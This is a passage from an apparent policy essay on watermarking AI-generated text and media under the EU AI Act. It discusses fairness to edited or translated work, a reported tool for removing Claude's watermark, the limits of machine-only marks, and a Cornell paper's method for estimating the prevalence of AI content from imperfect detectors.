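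Anthropic replies that only the words Claude chooses carry the watermark, so a text in which Claude corrected a few commas will probably contain too little of it to detect. This addresses the worry about proofreading, but not the worry of a second-language writer who has Claude translate an essay.

Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, defends the broad use of marks on legal grounds. The Act does not require marks for standard editing, but it does not forbid them. Edwards argues that marks would be almost useless if the law allowed them only on wholly AI-written text, since their purpose is to alert readers, not to establish who wrote what. On this view, the unfairness comes from what readers assume. That is true, but it does not help a novelist whose readers assume that AI wrote the whole book. The Code allows detectors to report what share of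 a text AI produced, or where the AI changes are, and requiring this where feasible would be a better answer.

Edwards also expects ordinary users to accept the marks while unscrupulous ones evade them, much as spammers ignored laws on labelling spam. A developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Edwards concludes that the tool does not breach the AI Act, because the Act's marking duty binds only providers, though it may breach Anthropic's terms of service. The tool does not put Anthropic in breach of the Act either, because the Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is feasible.

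Edwards worries more that platforms will treat a mark, or a missing one, as a sign that content is false or illegal. According to a UK parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites, no major platform was yet filtering content by its watermark.

Ball objects that the law promises people clear information but relies on marks that only software can read. Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The duty to disclose deepfakes helps in some cases, but not in Ball's example, because it does not apply to private use. A free checker helps only those who already suspect the image and know which company's tool to try. The interoperability deadline should make the right tool easier to find. Most people cannot check text for Claude's watermark, and the Code sets no deadline for providers to open their detectors to everyone.

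### Measuring AI content in bulk

*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a paper by three researchers at Cornell University, argues that a watermark too weak to determine whether one essay is AI-made can still help to estimate how many essays are. The paper compares this to how epidemiologists test wastewater to find out how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone.

The arithmetic reverses the earlier calculation of a detector's precision. If a test flags a share *q* of all items, catches a share *t* of the marked ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share that is really marked is

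π = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a platform checks a random sample of 100,000 posts with a poor test that catches 60% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 12,800 posts, so *q* is 12.8% and π is 0.118/0.59, or 20%. The test misses 8,000 marked posts, and one flag in 16 is wrong. Even so, chance variation in the sample would usually move the estimate of π by less than half a percentage point.

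The Cornell researchers argue that this use avoids several of the problems above. Nobody faces punishment because of a single result, so users have less reason to remove the marks, and removing them across a whole platform would be difficult. Letting more people use the detector also does less harm. A university that learned how much of its students' work was AI-made could redesign its assessments instead of accusing individuals.

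In their first scenario, a music service could report how much AI-generated music appears in each genre or receives a share of each royalty pool. The mark on a lightly edited song would be too weak to justify withholding the artist's income, but the song would still count towards the total. Their second scenario is scientific publishing, where a large preprint server has stopped accepting unreviewed surveys and position papers in computer science because AI-written submissions overwhelmed its moderators. The server assessed the growth in such papers only roughly, and watermarks could let it measure that growth.

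The estimate depends on accurate values of *t* and *f*. The researchers consider watermarks largely calibrated by design, because the same protocol controls how marks are added and detected. That holds for unedited output, but people edit and paraphrase text before posting it. If editing had cut *t* to 40% in the example, the true share would be 30%, not 20%. A platform would need to measure how well marks survive on its own site. The estimate would also include human work translated by AI and miss all output from models that don't add marks. The researchers expect these omissions to be small because a few large providers dominate the market.

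Bulk measurement also needs a representative sample of content, which usually only the platform has. The Code gives independent researchers free, unlimited use of the detectors, but its rules for providers do not entitle researchers to the posts, songs or essays they would need to test. A platform that profits from AI-generated music may not want to publish how much of its catalogue that music makes up.

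The researchers acknowledge that watermarks could identify users and that forged marks could distort the count of AI-generated content. Policymakers might also treat marking as an easy substitute for deciding what to do about that content, but a reliable figure for its prevalence does not determine how much of it is acceptable.
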